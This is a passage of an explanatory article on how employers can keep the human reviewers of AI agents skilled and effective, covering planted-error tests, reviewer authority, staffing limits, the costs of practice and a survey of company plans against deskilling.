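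All of these methods involve watching people closely at work, and an employer could use the data to decide on pay or dismissals. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this risk and also mention Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. A reviewer judged by review time can leave the list open while she answers email, and one judged by rejections can refuse a few harmless payments. Reviewers can also warn one another about planted errors.

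Twenty planted errors are too few to justify giving one person a bonus or a warning, but a team's results can show whether its workload is too high. The company could therefore base decisions only on team results, let reviewers see their own results, and promise this before testing starts.

France's data protection authority, CNIL, asks managers to assess how well each employee challenges AI output. Goel and colleagues report that this has helped sustain critical thinking, but give no figures. A manager's judgment is harder to game than a measure of time spent, though employees may learn to challenge AI mostly when the manager is watching.

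### Authority, targets and staffing

A supervisor who finds a mistake has to be free to act on it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers have the expertise to judge the agent's work, gain nothing from the output they approve, and have no productivity targets that discourage careful checking. At the ticket company, the reviewer would be able to pause a batch without asking permission and would not report to a manager whose bonus depends on how many refunds go out.

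False alarms would keep passengers waiting, so a second person should decide quickly whether to resume. The reviewer should face no penalty for a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, or she will soon stop using her authority to pause. Mitchell and colleagues propose these rules but did not test them on supervisors of agents, so the case for them rests on how people respond to incentives.

A minimum staffing rule limits how much work an agent may do for each person available to check it. The ten reviewers in the earlier example together checked 2,000 actions a day, which took each of them six hours and forty minutes and left little time for breaks or practice. If the company limits checking to five hours a day per person, it needs 14 reviewers at work, and about 16 on staff if one in ten is away on a typical day. When only 12 are at work, they can check 1,800 actions, so the agent's limit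 for that day should fall to that number.

Before widening an agent's role, the company can also test the people who will supervise it. If it wants to let the agent send large batches of payments, it could give supervisors copies of old data with serious errors added. In one exercise, it could stop the agent halfway through a batch so that supervisors have to work out which passengers the agent has already paid. As in pilot training, the scenarios should be unfamiliar.

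Passing a short test is weaker evidence than it seems. If a supervisor catches all 10 errors in a test, the company can be 95% confident only that she catches at least 74% of similar errors. To show with the same confidence that she catches at least 90%, she would have to catch 29 out of 29. If supervisors fail, the company can train them or keep the agent in its narrower role.

### What practice costs

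Time without AI reduces output. The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026) reports that David Martin, who co-wrote the BCG article, suggested workers go without AI for one week every quarter. Suppose an agent lets a programmer finish three times as many repairs as she could alone. Working without it for one week in thirteen would reduce her repairs over the year by about 5%. If only three of the company's ten programmers did this, the company's total would fall by about 1.5%.

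Working without AI to stay in practice can also make the work worse, and the harm may be greatest when the work is done by the people who most need to learn. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, Pedersen and colleagues found that less experienced doctors detected polyps of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations with AI, compared with 31.9% before they had it. If that difference is due to the software, such a doctor who does 100 examinations without it will find polyps of this size in about eight fewer patients. Experienced doctors did no better with the software, so their unaided practice would probably do patients little harm.

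Employers can avoid much of this harm by having staff practice on old cases. A programmer can look for a fault that the company has already repaired, and a refund reviewer can check a past list whose errors are known. This still takes time, but no customer gets a worse result. This kind of practice is less realistic than live work, which is one reason the FAA wants pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights as well as in simulators.

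Whether practice is worth a 5% loss depends on how much skill it preserves, and the aviation and endoscopy guidance doesn't include a figure for that. The case for practice is strongest for skills that people need at short notice or use to spot hidden mistakes.

### How many employers have a plan

The best available figures on how companies are responding to deskilling come from BCG's June 2026 survey of 70 senior executives. Goel and colleagues report that one in ten companies has a strategy or targeted initiatives against it, and that a third have not explicitly discussed it. Half of the executives said they were already seeing skills decline.

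Even if the 70 had been a random sample, the true share of companies with a plan could be from about 5% to 19%. BCG also sells advice on managing staff and AI, so it benefits if executives worry about loss of skill. The survey asked about loss of skill in general, and the share with a plan for people who supervise agents may be lower.

Some existing plans are only loosely connected to people's jobs. One Indian bank holds a session without AI on the first Friday of each month, with case studies, design exercises, team reviews and industry briefings. These sessions may well keep people thinking, but a loan officer who no longer assesses applications by hand would get no practice at it from a case study about something else. An American telecommunications company is introducing a yearly three-day contest to build prototypes without AI. Some organizations also include deliberate AI errors in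 their training, which is closer to what a supervisor has to handle.
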